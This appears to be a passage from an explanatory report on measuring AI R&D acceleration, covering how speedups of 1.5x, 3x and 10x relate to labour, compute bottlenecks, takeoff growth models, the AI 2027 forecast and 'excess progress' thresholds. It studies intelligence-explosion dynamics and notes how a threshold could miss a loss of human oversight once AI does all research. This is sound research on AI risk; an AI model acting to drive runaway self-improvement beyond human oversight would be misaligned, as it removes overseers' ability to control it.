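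The table applies the formula to three possible shares. Its second column uses the square root to show how productive researchers would have to be.

| Algorithmic progress | Researcher productivity needed | Aggregate progress if algorithms supply 40% | If they supply 50% | If they supply 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21x | 1.47x | 1.09x | 1.11x | 1.13x |
| 1.5x | 2.25x | 1.2x | 1.25x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 4x | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.6x |
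| 3x | 9x | 1.8x | 2x | 2.2x |
| 5x | 25x | 2.6x | 3x | 3.4x |
| 9x | 81x | 4.2x | 5x | 5.8x |

Researchers would therefore need to be about nine times as productive to reach Anthropic's 2x, and about 81 times as productive to reach OpenAI's 5x. With a flat 25% tax instead of the square root, they would need to be only 3.7 times as productive to reach Anthropic's threshold. The table also shows that Anthropic staff's guess of 12x for their own productivity need not contradict METR's estimate of about 2x aggregate progress, since 12x converts to 2.2x at equal shares. However, both figures are too rough for this match to confirm either one.

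Nobody knows the exact share, but Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that help narrow it down. Training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010. One estimate puts algorithmic progress in pre-training at 3x a year, and two estimates for the whole development process put it at 3.5x and 10x. If compute grows 4.5x a year, algorithms account for 42%, 45% and 60% of progress under these estimates. Anthropic's 2x then requires algorithmic progress to speed up by 2.7x to 3.4x, a fairly small range compared with the disagreement over labour. The choice of estimate has a larger effect on what an algorithmic multiple means in practice. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress brings a 27x efficiency gain per year if the normal rate is 3x, but 1,000x if it is 10x.

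All these conversions assume that compute grows as usual. In Anthropic's example, if compute grew 9x in the year instead of 3x, algorithms would have to improve only twice as fast to double aggregate progress. If compute stopped growing, they would have to improve four times as fast.

Algorithms and compute may also be harder to separate than the formula implies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales, and that better data may account for most software progress. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as far as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a laboratory could triple its algorithmic progress and gain little overall until it had more chips.

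### How much compute holds research back

The step from labour to algorithms is the most disputed in the chain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the dispute with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so if the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have shifted heavily towards compute. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make compute a weak bottleneck.

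Whitfill and Wu get the opposite result from the same data when they change one assumption and require a useful experiment to be close in size to the largest current models, or at least to grow in proportion to them. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

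Neither result deserves much confidence. The sample contains 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The later estimate of 90% for experiments suggests a very different ratio. A constant error would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

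Other work assumes a hard bottleneck from the start. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the model. On that assumption, AI could multiply research labour by any amount without improving algorithms faster. Practitioners also worry about compute, and most of the AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

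The best reply to the view that experiments are a bottleneck is that laboratories waste compute because researchers have limited time for careful thought. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson called the need for experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, but listed eight ways in which abundant AI labour might reduce that constraint. AI could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and plan experiments across the whole laboratory instead of team by team. It could also rely more on small tests, since OpenAI had predicted GPT's performance from experiments with one ten-thousandth of the compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts and better software around the model, need no large experiments. Davidson concluded that 10x software progress was plausible, but said an extreme version of the bottleneck view would cap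 it at 2x or 3x.

A commenter on the transcript gave the sceptics some evidence by pointing out that academia and open-source projects have far more contributors than the leading laboratories, yet have made relatively little progress on language models, presumably because they lack compute. The comparison is suggestive, but those contributors also lack the laboratories' data, coordination and trade secrets.

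Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a laboratory with the same compute as today's but fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make far less algorithmic progress should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to make far more. The comparison is persuasive evidence that labour matters now, but weaker evidence of how much additional labour would help, because when labour and compute are complements, cutting labour slows research more than adding labour speeds it up. If the two are equally important today and their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research to 0.18x, but a tenfold increase raises it only to 1.8x.

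How much the dispute matters depends on how far labour has grown. Economists often combine two inputs with the formula

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where R is research effort, L is labour, K is compute for experiments and σ is the elasticity of substitution. All three quantities start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × K. The next table holds compute fixed and assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort.

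| Elasticity of substitution | 3x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate) | 1.9x | 35x | No ceiling |
| 1 (square root) | 1.7x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.7x | 6x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 1.5x | 2x | 2x |
| Near 0 (their lower estimate) | 1x | 1x | 1x |

The 0.83 row matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which finds that even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30x. That ceiling is far above any published threshold. An elasticity of 0.5 would cap algorithmic progress at 2x and, with equal shares, aggregate progress at 1.5x. AI research labour could then not take a laboratory past Anthropic's threshold without faster growth in compute.

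At 3x labour, every row except the last gives between 1.5x and 1.9x, so a measurement at today's modest speedups could hardly distinguish a 2x ceiling from no ceiling. Greenblatt's 2.5x for the same labour is higher than any of them, which means he gives labour more than half the weight.

Chan and colleagues, like Whitfill and Wu, think the crux is whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow this way, but say it is unclear whether they must. A laboratory could find out more by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, though this would be expensive. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would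 be guesses, but they would at least bear on the most important step.

The choice of speedup should depend on the threshold's purpose. Greenblatt prefers labour acceleration for discussing misalignment because it describes what the AI can do and depends less on chip supplies or the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Someone worried about adaptation lag needs to measure aggregate progress, since society has to adapt to new capabilities whatever produced them.

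## What 1.5x, 3x and 10x mean in takeoff models

A laboratory whose algorithms improve at three times the old pace might reach ten times within months, or it might stay near three for years and then slow down. Researchers use takeoff models to estimate which is more likely by modeling how the pace changes as AI does more of the research. In most of these models, the multiple applies to the rate of algorithmic progress with computing power held fixed, and the multiples below do too unless the text names another quantity.

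### The growth law

Most takeoff models share the growth law behind Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold acceleration. It is easier to read as a growth rate:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

As before, A is software efficiency, E is research input, λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant that sets the units. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. If β = 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time A doubles.

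A laboratory staffed by people therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace, so researchers can estimate r = λ/β from historical data. While progress is steady, the growth of E exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. This means r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If efficiency doubles three times while research input doubles twice, r is 1.5.

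Once AI does all the research, E doubles whenever A does, because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The extra researchers multiply the pace by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if r is above 1. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare this to human population growth, in which more people produced more food and more ideas for producing it. The population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Such growth eventually levels off, and they expect r for AI to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

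### Published estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This figure is a compromise between eight months for training, which leaves out later improvements to the model, and about four months for running costs, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

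The table lists the resulting range for r alongside other estimates, including those by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill. Chan and colleagues took their parameters from Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate by | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training of image-recognition models | About 1.4 |
| Epoch AI | Running of chess, linear-programming and problem-solving software | 0.8, 1.1 and 3.5 |
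| Eth and Davidson | AI software, allowing for limited compute | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, counting new capabilities and allowing for limited compute | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three subfields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 (the 90% intervals together span 0.4 to 3.2) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pre-training algorithms, against all research inputs including compute | 1 |

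None of these estimates measures exactly the quantity in the growth law. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by the number of people who published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Most estimates track how efficiently models are trained, but the number of automated researchers that can run on the available chips depends on how efficiently models run. Chan and colleagues list reasons why r could be higher than estimated. Most studies omit improvements made after pre-training, and they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to several less capable ones, even though no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace an exceptional one. Compute also grew rapidly in the years studied, which biases the estimates upward.

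Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software feedback alone would make progress accelerate, and the table gives little reason to change that estimate much. They raise the chance to 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to 90% if robots build them too, because the r values of the separate loops add up. The chip loops take longer, since factories have to produce the new chips before anyone can use them.

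### Five doublings from 3x and from 10x

Suppose β = 1 and a laboratory's software efficiency has been doubling every 12 months. AI then takes over all the research and the pace immediately rises to 3x, so the next doubling takes 4 months. If r = 1.2, each later doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and the first five take about 15 months in total (4 + 3.5 + 3.0 + 2.6 + 2.3). If r = 0.8, each later doubling takes 115% as long as the one before, and the first five take about 27 months. At the old pace, five doublings would have taken 60 months.

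| r | Time for five doublings from 3x | Pace afterwards | Time for five doublings from 10x | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27 months | 1.5x | 8 months | 5x |
| 1 | 20 months | 3x | 6 months | 10x |
| 1.2 | 15 months | 6x | 5 months | 20x |

The table holds the pace constant within each doubling, as Chan and colleagues' calculation does. If the pace changes continuously, the times from 3x are 14 and 29 months instead of 15 and 27.

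Over these five doublings, which make software 32 times as efficient, the starting speed matters more than r. From a 10x start, they take less than nine months even if the speedup is already shrinking, so someone who needs two years to prepare for that much progress is hardly better off at r = 0.8 than at r = 1.2. But r does matter later. From a 3x start, the laboratory returns to its old pace after about three more doublings if r = 0.8, but keeps getting faster if r = 1.2.

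Taken literally, r = 1.2 implies unlimited progress in under three years. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested the growth law mainly on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, so the law is a better guide to the first doublings than to later ones.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish the *initial speed-up*, which comes from replacing a human workforce with a much larger automated one, from the *acceleration* that may follow. The year and a half that Chan and colleagues give for reaching 10x includes only the acceleration. If automation itself brought a jump to 3x, the laboratory would go from 3x to 10x in about four months with the same parameters. With r = 1.2 and a 12-month doubling time, it would take about 20 months.

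### Why the feedback is weak at 1.5x

These calculations apply only when AI does all the research, and at 1.5x people still do most of it. Suppose AI does 40% of a researcher's work six times as fast as before, which makes the researcher 1.5x as productive overall. If better software then doubles the AI's speed to 12x, the researcher's multiple rises only to 1.58x, because the other 60% of the work still takes the same amount of time. Research input rises by about 5%, whereas under full automation it would have doubled.

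With r = 1.2, research input has to rise by 78% for every doubling of efficiency to keep the pace from falling. A laboratory at 1.5x gets almost none of that increase from its AI, so it still depends on hiring people and buying chips. More capable AI may also take over some of the remaining 60%, which can keep a speedup rising under partial automation.

Speeding up algorithmic progress by 1.5x requires considerably more help from AI than raising researcher productivity by 1.5x, but people would still be the bottleneck. In the growth law, a 1.5x speedup therefore shows that AI has become useful to research, but gives little evidence about whether the feedback will become self-sustaining.

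### The multiples in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By mid-2027 OpenBrain has automated most of its research and reached a progress multiplier of 10x, and it does so before building an AI that surpasses the best human researchers.

The scenario rests on a separate forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which defines the multiplier as the number of weeks it would take without any post-2024 AI to match one week of algorithmic progress with it. *Takeoff Forecast* assigns a multiplier to each of four milestones, assuming no growth in training compute. The last two columns give its median times to the next milestone.

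| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiple | Time to the next, people only | Time to the next, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding for AI research, at the level of the best coder and 30 times faster | 5x | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, at the level of the best researcher and 30 times faster | 25x | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best researcher | 250x | 95 years | 2 months |
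| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best human | 2,000x | | |

The times with AI come from a simulation in which the multiplier rises gradually between milestones. At a constant 25x, 19 years of human research would take about nine months. In the simulation it takes four months, because the multiplier is rising towards 250x. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, but if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

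All three candidate thresholds come before the superhuman AI researcher. At 1.5x and 3x, AI does not yet do all the coding. By 10x it does, and it is a little under halfway, on a logarithmic scale, from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. The original *AI 2027* timelines model assumed that half the growth in effective compute needed for a superhuman coder would bring half the speedup, again on a logarithmic scale. Under that assumption, 1.5x is about a quarter of the way from 1x to the superhuman coder, and 3x is about two-thirds of the way.

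In this forecast, the stage after 3x is full automation of coding, with human scientists still choosing the experiments and directing large teams of AI agents. The next step may come without warning. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, in which case the pace would go almost directly from 5x to 25x.

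The multipliers are guesses. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster, then estimate how this would help a laboratory that is short of compute. It could concentrate its chips on the most valuable project (1.5x to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), waste less compute on mistakes (1.2x to 2x) and test more in each experiment (1.1x to 1.5x). After a reduction for the blind spots that identical copies of one AI would share, the product is 5.8x, which they lower to 5x.

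The same method gives 417x for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject this as too high and use 25x, based on two calculations from small surveys. One calculation starts from the guesses of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, which ranged from 1.5x to 20x for aggregate progress in a similar scenario.

They acknowledge that the implausible 417x is a reason to suspect that 5x is also too high. If full automation of coding brought only a 3x speedup, a laboratory would cross a 3x threshold just as its AI took over the last of the coding, so the threshold would give no warning before that milestone.

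### The revised AI Futures model

In December 2025, AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario, replaced these models with a single three-stage model (AI Futures, 2025). In this model, AI first automates coding, then *research taste* (the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The speedup from fully automated coding depends partly on how scarce compute for experiments is.

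As compute runs short, further gains in coding matter less, so a very fast takeoff usually requires research taste to improve quickly enough to sustain the feedback by itself. In the model's median case, taste improves too slowly to do this, and each doubling of the research speedup would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only factor. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations.

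A fast takeoff is still possible with slower feedback, because the laboratory's compute also grows in the new model. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because laboratories might shift to research that needs less compute.

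The revision also reduced how much AI speeds up progress before coding is fully automated. The old timelines model implicitly assumed that a constant 2x research speedup would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years.

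If AI gives less help at each stage before full automation, a laboratory that reaches a 3x speedup is closer to the superhuman coder than the old rule suggests. Short timelines and fast takeoffs also tend to occur together in the model. The feedback is at least as strong as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027.

### When 3x and 10x refer to labour

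Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* applies the same multipliers to research labour, where they are easier to reach.

Greenblatt expects AI at 3x labour to seem about as smart as a quite junior engineer, but with far more knowledge, speed and persistence. It would sometimes do very stupid things, and would help partly by working closely with people and partly by completing longer tasks alone. AI at 10x would seem as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task might bring more than 30x, though he considers this very unclear. He expects 3x AI to arrive more than a year before AI that is superhuman across the board.

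He also guessed that AI could complete four-hour tasks at 3x and two-day tasks at 10x, though he put question marks after both. These guesses have not held up well. Cunningham and colleagues report that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was beating human researchers who had up to 40 hours for an optimisation problem. Greenblatt himself estimated an engineering speedup of only 1.6x for that month. Optimisation problems suit AI unusually well, and the same generation of models often failed at complex debugging. Even so, inferring the speedup from task length would have given 10x labour when the actual figure was probably below 2x.

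### Models in which the speedup fades

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the supply of people and compute stopped growing. To answer this, they multiply three quantities: the return to research, the rise in AI capability from more efficient algorithms, and the rise in research effort from more capable AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

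They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. For the second quantity, they use the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7 times. The remaining quantity then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must increase the laboratory's research effort by at least about 15%.

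The available evidence suggests that research effort grows by at most 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported a 4x productivity gain, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points. At 15% per point, research effort would have grown more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate, and higher personal productivity does not raise total research effort by the same factor, so the true figure is probably below 9%.

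The result is uncertain because nobody has measured the decisive quantity directly, and a different self-report can reverse the answer. The 12x that Anthropic staff guessed in the informal polls would pass the test if their model scored no more than 17 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fail otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be increasing, citing OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet reached the required strength but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

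The test also shows a weakness in any threshold based on the size of a speedup, because passing depends on how much the next gain in capability adds to research. A laboratory at 3x would fail if its newer models added little to its research effort, while one at 1.5x could pass if every ECI point added 20%.

A speedup can also be large but brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and eliminating it reduces the total to 50. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double, which is one normal year of progress in the earlier example. A laboratory running at 10x would reach that limit in about five weeks. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes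 few resources, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs.

For similar reasons, they think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in narrow, easily checked abilities than across the board. In that case, a multiple based on coding and mathematics benchmarks could reach 3x while progress in messier work remained slow.

Training time could limit the higher multiples in particular. At 1.5x, a three-month training run spans four and a half months' worth of progress at the old pace. At 10x it spans two and a half years' worth, so the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Forethought suggests that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues note that laboratories could also keep improving an existing model instead of retraining it from the beginning, but they found no direct evidence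 on how far either approach can go.

Forecasters were also sceptical of a large speedup when METR surveyed them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. This 3x aggregate progress would require about 5x algorithmic progress if compute and algorithms normally contribute equally.

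### What makes 3x an early or a late warning

The answer depends first on how much of the research is automated when a laboratory reaches 3x. In *Takeoff Forecast*, people still do some of the coding and choose all the important experiments at that point, and AI has several stages of progress left. Davidson's danger line is based on the assumption that 3x would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of research tasks, which puts 3x at a later stage of automation. If compute for experiments is scarce enough, even full automation might bring only a 3x speedup. A 3x threshold would then give no warning before full automation, and what followed would depend only on r.

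A still tighter bottleneck could cap algorithmic progress at 2x. No takeoff would follow, but AI could be doing all the research while the laboratory stayed below a 3x threshold indefinitely. Anyone relying on that threshold to detect a loss of human oversight would miss that loss. If a laboratory did sustain 3x through AI labour alone, that would show that the tightest bottleneck models are wrong and make the faster takeoff models more credible.

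How quickly a laboratory goes from 3x to 10x depends on r and on the doubling time before the speedup. If research is fully automated, this step takes about 4 months with Chan and colleagues' parameters and about 20 months with r = 1.2 and a 12-month doubling time. If r is 1 or less, it never happens through feedback alone. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which is longer than either period. For those practices, 3x is a late warning in any model where research is already fully automated and r is clearly above 1. It is early enough for measures a laboratory can take within weeks, such as reporting to a government or halting a training run.

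Anthropic may already be near this point. METR's central estimate of 2x aggregate progress there converts to about 3x algorithmic progress if algorithms normally account for half of all progress. However, METR compared Anthropic with its own past and did not isolate AI's contribution. The measurement also covers well-defined tasks, where a growth spurt would be most likely to appear. If this is a spurt, the pace should fall back as the easy gains run out. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the pace would instead reach 5x by the time AI could do all of the coding.

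## Level, duration or rate of increase

A measured speedup of 2x does not show how long the faster pace has lasted or whether it is still rising. Suppose one laboratory has improved its models at twice the baseline rate for two years, while another reached 2x last month, up from 1.2x half a year ago. Both meet a threshold of 2x, but only the first meets one that also requires the pace to last a year. A threshold based on the rate of increase would single out the second laboratory instead. Several of the published thresholds combine a multiple with a duration, but none sets a numerical rate of increase.

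### Excess progress

*Excess progress* combines the multiple and its duration in one figure. It is the progress beyond what the baseline rate would have given, counted in years of baseline progress. If a laboratory runs at k times the baseline rate for T years,

excess progress = (k − 1) × T

Anterola and colleagues use this quantity to compare Anthropic's doubling with OpenAI's fivefold pace. They first assume that capability grows exponentially at a baseline rate b. After T years at k times that rate, capability is e^(kbT) times its starting value, compared with e^(bT) on trend. The ratio of the two is e^((k−1)bT), which equals (k − 1) × T years of growth at the baseline rate. A year at 2x therefore gives one extra year. OpenAI's pace gives 4 × m/12 extra years after m months, or one extra year after three months. The answer is the same if capability grows linearly, because the lead over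 the trend is then (k − 1)bT points.

The derivation assumes that Anthropic's doubling lasts a year, although its policy sets no minimum duration. It also assumes that both companies' baselines are equally fast. If progress in 2024 ran at 1.5 times the average for 2018 to 2024, three months at OpenAI's pace would give about 1.6 extra years of progress, measured at that average rate.

| Rule or question | What speeds up | Multiple and duration | Excess progress |
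|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if the doubling lasts a year | Aggregate progress | 2x for 12 months | 1 year |
| OpenAI, if "several months" means three | Aggregate progress | 5x for 3 months | 1 year |
| OpenAI, if it means six | Aggregate progress | 5x for 6 months | 2 years |
| Davidson's pause rule | Algorithmic progress | 2x for 18 months | 1.5 years |
| Davidson's shorter variant | Algorithmic progress | 2x for 6 months | 0.5 years |

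Davidson's two rules, in the last two rows, count years of algorithmic progress rather than aggregate progress, so his 1.5 years are not a stricter requirement than Anthropic's one year. If algorithms normally supply half of aggregate progress and compute stays on trend, his rules correspond to 0.75 and 0.25 extra years of aggregate progress.

A 3x threshold is much harder to reach if the speedup must last two years than if it has no minimum duration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether six years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, might fit into two. That would mean a 3x speedup for two years, or four extra years of progress. Forecasters thought this unlikely, though their estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

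Anthropic may already have gained about one extra year of progress. METR found that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's benchmark estimate is a 1.9x speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, which over twelve months means between 0.5 and 1.8 extra years. The central estimate implies roughly the same gain as three months at 5x, but the common floor that Anterola and colleagues propose would not take effect, because it requires the 5x pace itself.

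AI's contribution to that extra year is harder to estimate. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, with great uncertainty. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share of the whole year's gain is probably lower.

Short measurement windows can give a high multiple of the baseline rate but little excess progress. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Claude Mythos Preview gained 16 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI in the 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5. That is 2.66 times the baseline rate, or 0.6 extra years of progress at that rate. Measured from Opus 4.6, it gained 9 points in 61 days, which raises the multiple to 3.29x but lowers the excess to 0.4 years. The scores come from a published chart, and misreading one by one point would shift the 61-day multiple by 0.37x and the 134-day multiple by 0.17x.

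Excess progress suits the concern about adaptation lag because it measures how far capabilities are ahead of the schedule defenders expected. But the same amount of excess progress is more dangerous when it accumulates faster. A laboratory can gain one extra year of progress by running at 1.5x for two years or at 10x for about 40 days. If an investigation then takes three months, the slower laboratory gains a further 0.13 years and the faster one gains 2.25 years.

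The rule also needs a time limit, since even a 1.1x pace produces an extra year of progress over a decade. Davidson's 18 months is a maximum, so a laboratory running at 4x would reach his threshold after nine months.

### What it takes to hold a speedup

In the growth law behind most takeoff models, a laboratory needs more and more help from AI to stay at a 2x speedup for years, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

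Let g be the rate at which people and chips make research input grow at baseline, just fast enough to keep algorithmic progress steady. By the definition of r that Davidson and colleagues use, software efficiency then grows at r × g, so making it grow k times as fast requires inputs to grow at k × g. People and chips still supply g of that, which leaves AI to supply the rest:

growth of AI's contribution to research input = (k − 1) × g

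r cancels out, so the condition holds however quickly ideas become harder to find. If research input normally doubles every year, holding algorithmic progress at 1.5x its normal rate requires AI's contribution to grow by 41% a year. At 2x, the contribution has to double each year. At 3x it has to grow fourfold a year, and at 5x sixteenfold.

Suppose AI doubles research input once and then stops improving. If progress is proportional to research input (λ = 1), the pace jumps to 2x. It falls to 1.33x after a year and 1.14x after two, and then approaches the old trend. The total excess progress is exactly one year, because hiring and buying chips would have taken that long to double the input. A lower λ makes the jump smaller and the decline slower, but leaves the total unchanged. A single tenfold gain would also fade, from 10x to 1.8x within a year. By then it would have produced 2.5 of its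 eventual 3.3 extra years of progress.

A minimum duration can therefore filter out fixed boosts from AI as well as lucky discoveries. The fixed doubling of research input gives an average pace of 1.58x over its first year, so it would not meet a rule requiring 2x for twelve months. A laboratory could meet such a rule through AI's help only if AI's contribution were still growing. Sustaining Anthropic's 2x aggregate progress, or about 3x algorithmic progress at equal shares, would require AI's contribution to quadruple every year, again assuming that research input normally doubles annually.

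The condition also means that the multiple can fall without the laboratory relying less on AI. In the example, the pace returns almost to trend while AI still doubles the laboratory's research input, and removing the AI would slow the research sharply. Someone worried about human control would need to track reliance on AI separately.

Sustaining a given speedup is easier than accelerating without more people or compute. Cunningham and colleagues test for such acceleration, which Chan and colleagues consider necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. A laboratory could sustain a 2x speedup for years while it kept hiring and buying chips, then slow down once its staff or compute stopped growing.

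### How fast coding speedups are growing

The most explicit published estimate of a rate of increase is for *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI. In its August 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, estimates that the current uplift is 2x and that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months.

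Going from 1.5x to 3x raises (uplift − 1) from 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings and takes 10 months. Going from 3x to 10x raises it from 2 to 9 and takes another 11 months. Kokotajlo expects a fully automated coder at about 20x, which would come 21 months after 2x at the same rate.

These are speedups in coding, and the resulting speedups in AI progress would be much smaller. In the earlier example, where coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and algorithms supply 40% of aggregate progress, a rise in coding uplift from 3x to 10x would raise aggregate progress only from about 1.07x to 1.10x. The effect would be larger if AI also took over more of the other research tasks. A laboratory's coding uplift could even rise steeply while algorithmic progress stayed at a constant multiple, because holding that multiple already requires growing help from AI.

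The five-month doubling time rests on thin evidence. In surveys of Anthropic staff, the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The later model, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for this gives about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the estimate in deference to two colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys also differed in method. The 1.25x is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean.

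Kokotajlo accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this would not affect the growth rate unless they now exaggerate more than before. He is right if people overstate the gain by a constant factor. If they instead add a constant amount, the growth rate changes a lot. Subtracting 0.2 from both answers gives 1.05x and 3.8x, which means the gain above 1x doubled almost six times instead of three and a half.

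Newer evidence on the rate of increase is mixed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who guessed 12x in October had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which would fit a doubling time of roughly three to four months. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI can complete in real work at OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations predict. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project (2026) published another update on 10 November, whose title predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, so the August assumption may already be out of date.

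### Acting on the rise

A trigger based on the rate of increase can warn decision-makers before the speedup becomes dangerous, which matters if the response takes a long time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that rapid progress may push them into hasty or unenforceable restrictions. That is more likely if they start preparing only when the speedup becomes dangerous. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's McCandlish says that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks increase. More exactly, the speed of progress determines how fast capabilities grow, while acceleration determines how soon a measurement of that speed will be out of date.

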